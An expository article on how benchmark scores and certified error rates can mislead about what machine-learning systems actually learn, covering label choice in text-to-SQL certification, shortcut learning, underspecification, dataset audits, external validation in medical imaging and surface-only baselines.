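*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of labels can change a certified error rate for text-to-SQL systems. These systems turn plain-language questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A wrong query usually returns a normal-looking table, so the user can't easily spot the mistake. One remedy is to let the system decline questions it is unsure of.

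In the study, a system writes 50 candidate queries for each question and groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group, and its confidence is that group's share of the usable candidates. The evaluator then chooses a confidence threshold on a set of calibration questions. If the system would give $k$ wrong answers on $n$ calibration questions at some threshold, the threshold is acceptable for a 10% limit when

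$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.10.$$

Conformal risk control guarantees that the system will answer wrongly on at most 10% of questions on average, if those questions are drawn in the same way as the calibration questions. A declined question doesn't count as an error. With half of the study's 508 questions used for calibration, the guarantee requires at most 24 wrong answers on those 254.

The guarantee depends on how evaluators decide that an answer is wrong. They commonly run the system's query and a reference query on one database and accept the answer if the results match. A query with a different meaning can therefore pass if the database has no rows that would make the results differ. One question in the benchmark asks for the first names of students who have both cats and dogs. The reference query takes the first names that occur among both cat owners and dog owners, so it would wrongly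 include "Anna" if one Anna had a cat and another had a dog. The supplied database contains no such case, so the flaw doesn't affect the results.

A stricter check requires the two queries to return the same result on every database in a suite. Two SQL experts produced a third set of labels by judging 1,028 answers from two systems without seeing the reference queries or either automatic verdict. They agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the share of questions each system answered wrongly under each set of labels, after calibration on the single database with a 10% limit.

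| Who decides what is wrong | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database | 9.89% | 9.84% |
| Suite of databases | 12.96% | 20.25% |
| SQL experts | 19.99% | 17.21% |

The mathematical guarantee held, since both systems' error rates stayed under 10% by the labels used for calibration. The experts judged the error rates to be roughly twice that. The stricter automatic check couldn't safely replace the experts either, because it gave a lower error rate than they did for one system and a higher one for the other. Reference queries can also make a system look worse than it is. One searches for a student called "timmothy" in lower case and finds nothing because the database has "Timmothy", so a system that returns the right phone number is marked wrong.

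The expert figures cover one run each of two of the study's four systems, and Liu and colleagues did this re-scoring after their planned analysis. Where the experts found a question too vague to judge, the figures use the suite's label. Liu and colleagues tried nine combinations of such choices, and in all of them the error rate from the expert re-scoring was 6.19 to 11.93 points above the rate the systems reported. The direction of the result therefore seems secure for these two systems, but its size is less certain.

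### Two tools with the same score

Even if all the conditions hold, including correct labels, the guarantee doesn't cover why the answers are right. Suppose the staffing agency has two tools. Tool A compares the applicant's certificate with the requirement. Tool B is the shortcut tool, which only checks whether the CV contains "certified". Suppose also that in the agency's records, every qualified applicant wrote "certified" and no unqualified applicant did.

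| Application | Cases in the test | Right answer | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required certificate, CV says "certified" | 1,000 | meets | meets | meets |
| No certificate, CV lacks the word | 1,000 | does not meet | does not meet | does not meet |
| Required certificate, CV says "licensed" | 0 | meets | meets | does not meet |
| Certificate for another trade, CV says "certified" | 0 | does not meet | does not meet | meets |

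Both tools get all 2,000 cases right, so no metric that compares their answers with the key can distinguish them. They differ only in the last two rows, where the test has no cases. Testing two million applications from the same agency would make the confidence interval extremely narrow, but those rows would still be empty.

Information theory gives a general version of this argument. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $S$ the surface of the input (here, whether the word occurs) and $C$ the content that determines the answer. $H(Y \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the surface is known, measured in bits. The information that the content adds is

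$$I(Y; C \mid S) = H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid S, C).$$

In the table, the word determines the answer, so $H(Y \mid S) = 0$ and the content adds no further information about it. Whenever $I(Y; C \mid S) = 0$, the best predictor that sees only the surface is as accurate as the best predictor that sees both surface and content, so even a perfect score on such data cannot show that a system used the content.

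Real data are rarely so tidy. In the earlier version of the example, with equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, the word "certified" gave the right answer 95% of the time. Knowing the word reduces the uncertainty about the answer from one bit to about 0.29 bits. A tool that scored 99% on a large test from those records would have to use something besides the word, which might be the certificate but might also be the applicant's last job title. A high score is therefore better evidence of understanding when surface cues predict the answer poorly, and a developer can measure how well they predict it with a baseline that uses only those cues.

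Verma makes the same argument about the fake-news collection. Each article has its publisher's house style and content that bears on its truth. No publisher in the collection has both true and false articles, so a rule based on content and a rule based on house style would make the same errors on it. Training then favours the rule that is easier to learn, which Verma argues is the one based on house style.

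### One hundred runs of the same model

Researchers have found real pairs like Tool A and Tool B by training the same model many times. The best-known case concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models solve much of this task with shortcuts, such as answering "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Their test set, HANS, includes many examples where that shortcut fails. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

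McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the small final layer that outputs the label and in the order of the training examples. On 9,815 held-out pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

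On the HANS examples that swap subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The average was 19%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so most copies were apparently following the word-overlap shortcut. When the first sentence was passive and the second reversed who did what ("The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor"), no copy scored above 4%. On examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

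The difference between the copies is probably more than noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that sorting the 100 copies by success on the word-overlap examples gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by "basin", a region of internal settings where the training error is low. The two groups had settled on different solutions to the same training problem. A developer who trained BERT once and looked only at its held-out score couldn't have known which group that copy belonged to.

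### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. They illustrate it with a simulated epidemic. In the standard model, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. An epidemic with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ and one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ both start growing at 0.2 per day. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first and about 30% in the second.

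The authors then looked for the same pattern in larger systems. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A much larger classifier also varied more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones (standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.1 points), so scale didn't remove the effect.

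Two of their other cases are closer to the uses that the AI Act regulates. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUROC varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera didn't easily explain the difference. They also trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how strongly each model associated particular professions with women, and compared this with the share of US workers in those professions who are women. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so models with almost the same score relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

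In all these cases the training data fit more than one rule, so a shortcut can score as well as a good rule, and sometimes higher. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the photographs don't show. If so, a classifier that ignored the ink would score lower on held-out photographs, and a developer who chose by score would discard it.

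### The fake-news audit

These studies used models from 2020 or earlier, but the problem persists. Verma's September 2026 audit covers a collection on which published systems routinely report scores above 98%. The best word-counting classifier scored 99.12%, with a 95% interval from 98.9% to 99.3%. The score is therefore quite certain, and Verma asked what it measures.

One classifier in the audit scored a perfect 1.000 using only the "subject" field that comes with each article. The real articles all have the subjects "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while the fake ones have six other subjects. Any system given this field can therefore get a perfect score without using the article text.

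After Verma removed the field, the news agency's name and the duplicates, a simple classifier still reached an F1 of 0.981. It reached 0.933 when trained on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set. Verma takes this as a sign that the task needs no real inference, since a program would not be expected to learn fact-checking from 543 examples. The argument is suggestive, not conclusive, because some genuine rules can also be learned from few examples. Deleting the 1,000 words with the most weight lowered F1 only to 0.926, so the remaining cue is probably spread throughout the style of the text.

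Verma also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that can use word order and context. On a random held-out sample, it beat the best word-counting classifier, with an F1 of 0.9993 against 0.9905. When the test articles came from subjects absent from the training data, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.26 and the word-counting classifier's to 0.81. DistilBERT labelled almost all of these articles fake, and only about 15% of those labels were right.

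Part of the drop again came from a badly placed threshold. With the best possible threshold, DistilBERT would have reached 0.80, still below the simpler classifier's 0.89 with its own best threshold. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, so the collapse could not have been predicted from that score. Over five training runs, its held-out score averaged 0.9999 and its score on the new subjects averaged 0.26.

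Verma tested only one model of this kind, with standard settings and no tuning, and the publishers and dates changed along with the subject. A different model might do better. But a developer choosing between these two by held-out score would have picked DistilBERT, which did far worse on the new subjects.

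## Does success on datasets the system has never seen prove more?

A good cross-dataset score is stronger evidence than a good held-out score, because it rules out shortcuts that work only in the training collection. The shortcut version of the recruitment tool, which outputs "meets" whenever a CV contains "certified", was right 95% of the time at the agency that supplied its training data. Suppose that at the second agency the word appears in the CVs of 390 of 500 qualified applicants and 110 of 500 unqualified ones. The tool then gets 390 answers right in each group, or 780 out of 1,000, which is the 78% that the company measured.

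A score on new data can mislead in both directions, though. If the second agency uses the same online application form, with a box marked "certified", the word may be just as good a cue there, and the shortcut tool would score about 95% again. A tool that does compare certificates with requirements could score 78% because the second agency's cases are harder.

### Shortcuts that fail on new data

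Datasets differ in format and style, and a classifier can learn those differences instead of its task. Fomin pooled 17 datasets of prompts for language models, six of which contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For those eleven, a classifier that recognises the source can label every prompt correctly. Fomin also trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

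Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out AUROC of 0.912 came from classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B. Across that model and three others, the gap between leave-one-dataset-out and ordinary cross-validation was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Individual datasets varied much more. Accuracy on one was 94.5% on held-out prompts but 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, while on another it was 97.9% and 96.7%. There was still a gap of 12.5 points across five datasets with both kinds of prompt, so the datasets with only one kind can't be the whole explanation.

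The held-out scores also did not predict where a classifier would fail. On one left-out collection of malicious prompts, the Llama-based classifier detected 98.9% and the classifier based on the smallest model detected none, although both had an AUROC above 0.99 in ordinary cross-validation.

To find out which features depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the weight $w_j$ that a classifier gives to feature $j$ with the weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ that it gives to the same feature after training without dataset $D_i$:

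$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature counts about as much whichever dataset is missing. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 fell below a cut-off of 0.5, so leaving out a single dataset cost each of them more than half its weight. (The cut-off is arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.3 gives 7 features and one of 0.7 gives 28.)

Fomin does not claim that these 14 features caused the gap. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. The 96.6% figure shows that the source of a prompt is easy to read from the activations, but it does not show that the malicious-prompt classifier uses that information. The leave-one-dataset-out test does establish that the ordinary score overstated how well the classifiers work on new collections, whatever the reason.

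Detectors of AI-written text have the same weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.34 out of 100 on one benchmark but concludes that many detectors rely on dataset-specific stylistic cues. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect across ten collections of human writing, from news to product reviews, and matching texts from 30 language models. Its detectors use 284 countable features of a text, such as parts of speech, readability and vocabulary.

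A detector trained and tested on the same collection had an average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for human and machine texts) of 0.903. When the test collection was left out of training, the average was 0.800. The score fell 23.3 points on one collection of stories but rose 1.2 on scientific writing. Leaving out a family of language models instead lowered the average slightly more, and for one family the score fell from 0.881 to 0.527. Much of what identified that family's texts as machine-written was therefore peculiar to it.

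Testing on new data can also reverse the ranking of two systems, as it did in Verma's fake-news audit. A neural network called Longformer beat the 284-feature detector by 0.907 to 0.832 on familiar material, but lost by 0.703 to 0.811 on four new collections with texts from models that neither system had trained on.

### Shortcuts that also work on new data

Leaving a dataset out of training removes only the cues unique to it. If the other datasets share a cue with it, the system can still use that cue as a shortcut when tested. Fomin lists this as one limit of the leave-one-dataset-out test, which understates the real gap when the datasets share a methodology.

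El Attar and colleagues' results include a cue that transfers very well. Three of their 284 features measure lexical richness, roughly how varied a text's vocabulary is. A detector that used only those three reached a macro F1 of 0.894 on the four new collections, well above the 0.811 reached with all 284, and it may well be the better detector. But vocabulary variety does not determine who wrote a text, and it also differs between people. Some human authors will score in the machine range, and a detector with no other features will misclassify them in every collection.

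*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) tests whether different datasets teach the same shortcuts in question answering, where a system finds the answer to a question in a given passage. It takes seven shortcuts known from SQuAD, a widely used dataset, and measures how much accuracy a model loses on questions where a shortcut is unavailable. Most of the models trained on other datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about as much as a model trained on SQuAD, or more. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD model. The two exceptions, models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, still relied significantly on three or four of the seven shortcuts.

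These models learned SQuAD's shortcuts from other data. If a developer trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another with the same shortcuts, relying on them would not lower its cross-dataset accuracy and could even raise it.

Sometimes the shared cue comes from the person who prepared the data. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked whether language models represent moral questions about rules differently from those about consequences. Shi paired each scenario with a question of each type, one using the wording "Given the social rule that..." and the other "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved...". Shi then used a simple classifier, usually called a probe or readout, to predict the type of question from the model's internal activations.

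The scenarios came from four sources, and Shi left out each in turn, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the model. The readout was right on 100%, 100% and 90% of the questions from three sources and 51.7% from the fourth. Shi's headline average of 96.7% excludes the fourth source, and including it lowers the average to 85.4%.

The readout scored 90% or more on three unseen sources, but this is limited evidence that it had found something general, because Shi's question templates were nearly the same across those sources. Each left-out source supplied new stories with familiar questions. The readout failed on the fourth source, which concerns excuses for not doing a duty. Both styles of question there open with the same words and differ only at the end, so the wording no longer helped.

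Shi also wrote 32 test items in wording the templates had not used. The readout got 19 of them right (59.4%). With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 74%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Two classifiers that only counted words and word pairs in the questions fell from 100% on the original test to 50% and 43.8% on these items. A hand-written rule that looked for telltale keywords got 75%. The new wording evidently still contained some surface cues, and the readout made less use of them than the keyword rule did.

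Shi concludes only that the model is sensitive to the style of the question, not that it reasons morally in two ways. Shifting the model's activations in the direction the readout had found changed its judgments, which is separate evidence that the model uses the signal. But the signal could still be little more than a trace of the wording.

### What a fall in the score leaves open

Suppose the company builds a second recruitment tool that does compare certificates with requirements. It is right about 98% of applicants who send a typed CV, but it has trouble reading scans and is right about only 68% of applicants who send one. At the first agency, nine in ten CVs are typed, so the tool's accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. At the second agency, only a third are typed, so the tool's accuracy is 78%.

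The shortcut tool got the same two scores, although it ignores the requirement and this tool applies it to every CV it can read. To tell the tools apart, the company would have to look at which applicants each one got wrong, because accuracy fell by the same amount for both.

A badly placed threshold can also lower the score, as it did for Verma's news classifiers. El Attar and colleagues give the same explanation for the low macro F1 in their hardest test, which held out both the collection and the family of language models. The macro F1 was only 0.602, although the AUROC was still 0.951.

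The proportion of human to machine texts probably contributed too. A detector that labels 81% of human texts and 81% of machine texts correctly has a macro F1 of 0.81 if the two kinds are equally common. If one kind makes up only 5% of the test, its macro F1 falls to about 0.59, because its mistakes on the common kind outnumber its correct answers on the rare one. El Attar and colleagues' detectors averaged 80.8% correct across the two kinds, which suggests they were better at the task than the figure of 0.602 implies.

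This may also explain some of Fomin's gap. The 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose best thresholds vary widely. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking suffers even when each ranks its own prompts well. Fomin could hardly avoid pooling, since AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset that has only malicious prompts.

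Developers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) sets out three tests. The first changes only the prompt, the second changes the language model, and the third changes the collection. A developer can also reset the threshold on a small sample of the new data. If accuracy recovers, the system could already rank the cases. If it recovers only in part, as with Verma's DistilBERT model, something else has gone wrong too.

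### External validation in medical imaging

In medical imaging, researchers usually test a system on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review from February 2026, calls independent validation at several centres the "non-negotiable minimum standard". It also argues that a model whose performance collapses at a new institution never learned the underlying biology. That inference is hasty, as one of the best-known studies in the field shows.

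Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the first two sources. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on Indiana's.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). A model that ranked every X-ray by its hospital's average rate, without using the image, reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It could identify the hospital from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but also from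 most other regions of the image.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether pneumonia detectors exploit this. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each set. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC at Indiana |
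|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks scored higher on X-rays from the training hospitals and lower on those from Indiana. Because Zech and colleagues varied only the split, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, stronger than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 alone.

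In fact that fall is easy to misread. On Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, the first network's AUROC was 0.805, and on NIH's alone it was 0.733. So at Indiana, with 0.815, it did no worse than within either of its own hospitals. The 0.931 was high because the combined test rewarded the network for telling the two hospitals apart, and Indiana's X-rays offered no such reward. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

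DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case. Several published COVID-19 detectors had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also gave the right answer. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data arranged the same way, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

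DeGrave and colleagues tested some explanations other than shortcuts for the fall in performance. Simpler networks did no better. The Spanish data counted patients as positive based on laboratory tests, which may not match what an X-ray shows, so they also tried counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist, but the gap remained. They then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the network's estimates far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Shortcuts are therefore a well-supported explanation, but the support comes as much from these further experiments as from the fall in performance.

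The half of the performance that remained wasn't all genuine either. Patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images, and the network gave higher odds of COVID-19 when DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulder region of a negative image to the top. The Spanish data had the same difference in positioning, so a network that relied on it would also have scored well there.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If men were infected more often than women in both places, a detector could use sex as a cue in both. They showed that a detector could do this, but not that theirs did. For positioning, they had evidence that their networks relied on the cue and that it carried over to new hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of the networks'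 performance came from genuine signs of the disease, and warned that external validation alone may not be enough to detect systems that rely on such cues.

Zech and colleagues gave a clinical example of a shortcut that transfers. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a tube as well. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see. Because hospitals generally use chest tubes, this network could pass external validation at many of them and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

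Researchers can look for cues in datasets before training a diagnostic model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", networks that test whether one kind of cue separates positive from negative cases in a dataset. If a detective's AUROC differs clearly from 0.5, the dataset contains that cue. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, image sharpness and contrast each separated positive from negative cases. In three datasets curated by medical professionals, neither did.

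One of those three, BIMCV, was also the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive images. Networks trained on the Spanish data still did badly elsewhere. The negative images came from a different Spanish collection, which may have introduced cues of its own, and a check for sharpness or contrast would miss any other kind of cue.

External validation is still valuable for its usual purpose, predicting performance. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* describes an independent pre-market test of a system that reads chest CT scans. On data from five institutions, the system was significantly worse than on its internal test at outlining diseased areas of the lung and at rating how likely COVID-19 was, but it outlined the lungs themselves just as well. A buyer would want to know about the weaker results even without knowing their cause.

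More recent work on breast cancer screening suggests that many of the problems at new sites come from thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, from March 2026, evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of the cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. In a trial run at 12 sites, with 9,266 cases and no effect on patients' care, the data differed enough that the threshold needed resetting. That shift wasn't proof that the system couldn't recognise cancer, since it had found more cancers than the first reader on the past mammograms.

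A change of equipment alone can cause such a shift. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial system on 22,673 mammographies from three devices in a Swiss screening programme. They compared one threshold for all devices with a separate threshold for each. The study included only 130 cancers, so the figures for each device rest on few cases. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, audited the settings of many British machines because software trained on images processed in one way may do worse on images processed in another, even though the settings have nothing to do with whether a woman has cancer.

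Researchers have to examine or change a system's inputs to find out what it relies on. *RoentMod* (2026), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, sorts most techniques for finding shortcuts into three groups, and external validation is not among them. The groups are heatmaps of influential regions, direct tests for a suspected shortcut, and images edited to add a condition the patient doesn't have or remove one they do.

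These techniques can miss problems too. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered parts of medical images and measured how well neural networks still performed. The scores showed strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but no sign of them for eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. Heatmaps were also limited for the eye photographs, because a network can focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature of it.

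## Can a simpler system reach the same score without the meaning?

Often it can. To check, a developer can build a second system that has no access to the meaning and score it on the same test, which requires no new data. If this surface-only baseline does nearly as well as the real system, the score is weak evidence that the real system understands the meaning.

### How to build the baselines

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure for baselines that use part of the input. The developer decides which part to keep and deletes the rest from the training examples and the test examples alike. Then the developer trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training data and scores it on the reduced test data. Training a new model gives the baseline a chance to learn any pattern in what is left. (Deleting part of the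 finished tool's own input is a separate test.)

The company behind the recruitment tool could build several baselines from its 9,000 training applications. A length-only model gets only the number of words in the CV. A word-count model gets how often each word occurs in the CV, but not the order of the words. A half-input model gets either the full CV or the job requirement, but not both. The CV-only version is especially useful for this tool because nobody can judge whether an applicant meets a requirement without knowing what it is. If that model beats guessing, something in the CV other than whether the applicant meets the requirement must correlate with the verdict.

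The margin is the system's score minus the score of the best surface-only baseline on the same test cases. A weak baseline makes the margin look too large, so the company should build the strongest one it can, for example by training a language model on the CVs instead of only counting words. It should choose the best baseline on separate validation data, because the baseline that scores highest on the test cases may have done so partly by luck, which would make the margin look too small.

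### A worked example

Suppose a new version of the tool gets 940 of 1,000 held-out applications right. Half of the applicants meet their requirement. The company trains its baselines and gets these results.

| System | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "meets" | None | 50% |
| Half-input model | Requirement only | 54% |
| Length-only model | Number of words in the CV | 61% |
| Word-count model | Words in the CV | 89% |
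| Half-input model | CV only | 92% |
| Recruitment tool | CV and requirement | 94% |

The tool is 44 points better than guessing but only two points better than a model that never received the requirement.

To find out whether two points could be chance, the company compares the answers application by application. Suppose the tool and the CV-only model are both right on 890 applications and both wrong on 30. The tool alone is right on 50 and the CV-only model alone on 30, so the margin is (50 − 30)/1,000, or 2 points. In paired resampling, a computer draws 1,000 applications at random from the test set, returning each one after drawing it, so that some occur twice and others not at all. It calculates the margin on that sample, repeats the process 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With this many applications, a formula gives nearly the same answer:

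$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.03 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0089.$$

The paired 95% interval for the tool's margin over the CV-only model runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the tool is probably a little better. If the company treated the two scores as results from separate tests, the interval would run from −0.2 to 4.2 points and include zero.

The tool was right on 50 (62.5%) of the 80 applications that the CV-only model got wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right on about 40.

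### The 2018 findings on inference data

Two papers from 2018 applied such baselines to natural language inference, the task for which McCoy and colleagues trained their 100 copies of BERT. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined SNLI, a large collection from Stanford, and its successor MultiNLI. For SNLI, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on these new sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test correctly, while always choosing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

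The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody", "no" or "never". To write a sentence that might be true, they added a cause or a purpose. To write one that had to be true, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the sample sentences for a caption about two running dogs mentioned animals outdoors and puppies chasing a stick. Length was also a cue, as about half of the sentences with at least 12 words were in the "might be true" class.

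Gururangan and colleagues then split each test into easy cases, which the classifier got right, and hard cases, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems, all given both sentences, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy cases and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such systems rely heavily on these cues. The drop fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because sentences without a giveaway word may be harder to judge for other reasons.

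Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets, using a model that saw only one of the two sentences. It clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six datasets and did no better on the other four. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that used both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues warn against claiming that a high-scoring system has "understood" language, and argue that real inference should depend on both sentences. They add that a model could do well on one sentence by using background knowledge, which is more legitimate than relying on a giveaway word. For example, a reader who knows some biology can judge "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", a sentence from one of their datasets, without seeing the other sentence.

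Replacing paid workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that see only one sentence of each pair also score well on inference data written by language models. After training on one model's sentences, they do much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests the models write in similar ways. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the main signs of a contradiction in SNLI.

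### The September 2026 audit

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applies a very simple baseline to 14 datasets and to a cleaned version of one of them. The baseline uses six features of a text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how often it uses hedging words such as "might", its word count, its average word length and its share of distinct words. For datasets of questions and answers, the baseline generally receives only the answer. The AUROC measures how well it separates the two classes, which in most of the truthfulness datasets are true and false answers.

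| Dataset | Subject | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | False answers from language models | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | False medical answers | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
| MultiNLI | Inference | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| SNLI | Inference | 0.591 | 0.578–0.605 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.588 | 0.574–0.601 |
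| SelfCheckGPT | False statements from language models | 0.580 | 0.547–0.613 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| ANLI | Inference | 0.559 | 0.534–0.584 |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 0.550 | 0.548–0.552 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 0.542 | 0.529–0.554 |
| TruthfulQA-476 | Cleaned version of TruthfulQA | 0.528 | 0.503–0.557 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 | 0.505–0.546 |
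| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
| RTE | Inference | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

The most striking result is for HaluEval QA, where correct answers average 2.3 words and false ones 11.2, so the baseline labels 94.4% of the answers correctly. Without the length features, its AUROC falls to 0.544. A detector of false answers that scored 94% on this dataset would do only about as well as the baseline. The problem also affects HaluBench, another benchmark, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA.

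In TruthfulQA, the main cue is negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues concede that this is partly legitimate, since the questions invite myths and the truthful reply is often a denial. But a system can learn to prefer denials without knowing which myths are false.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if its figure in the table is low. SNLI gets only 0.591, although in 2018 models given just one sentence of each pair could predict two-thirds of its labels. Six features are a weak baseline, and Namjoo and colleagues say that richer ones may reveal more.

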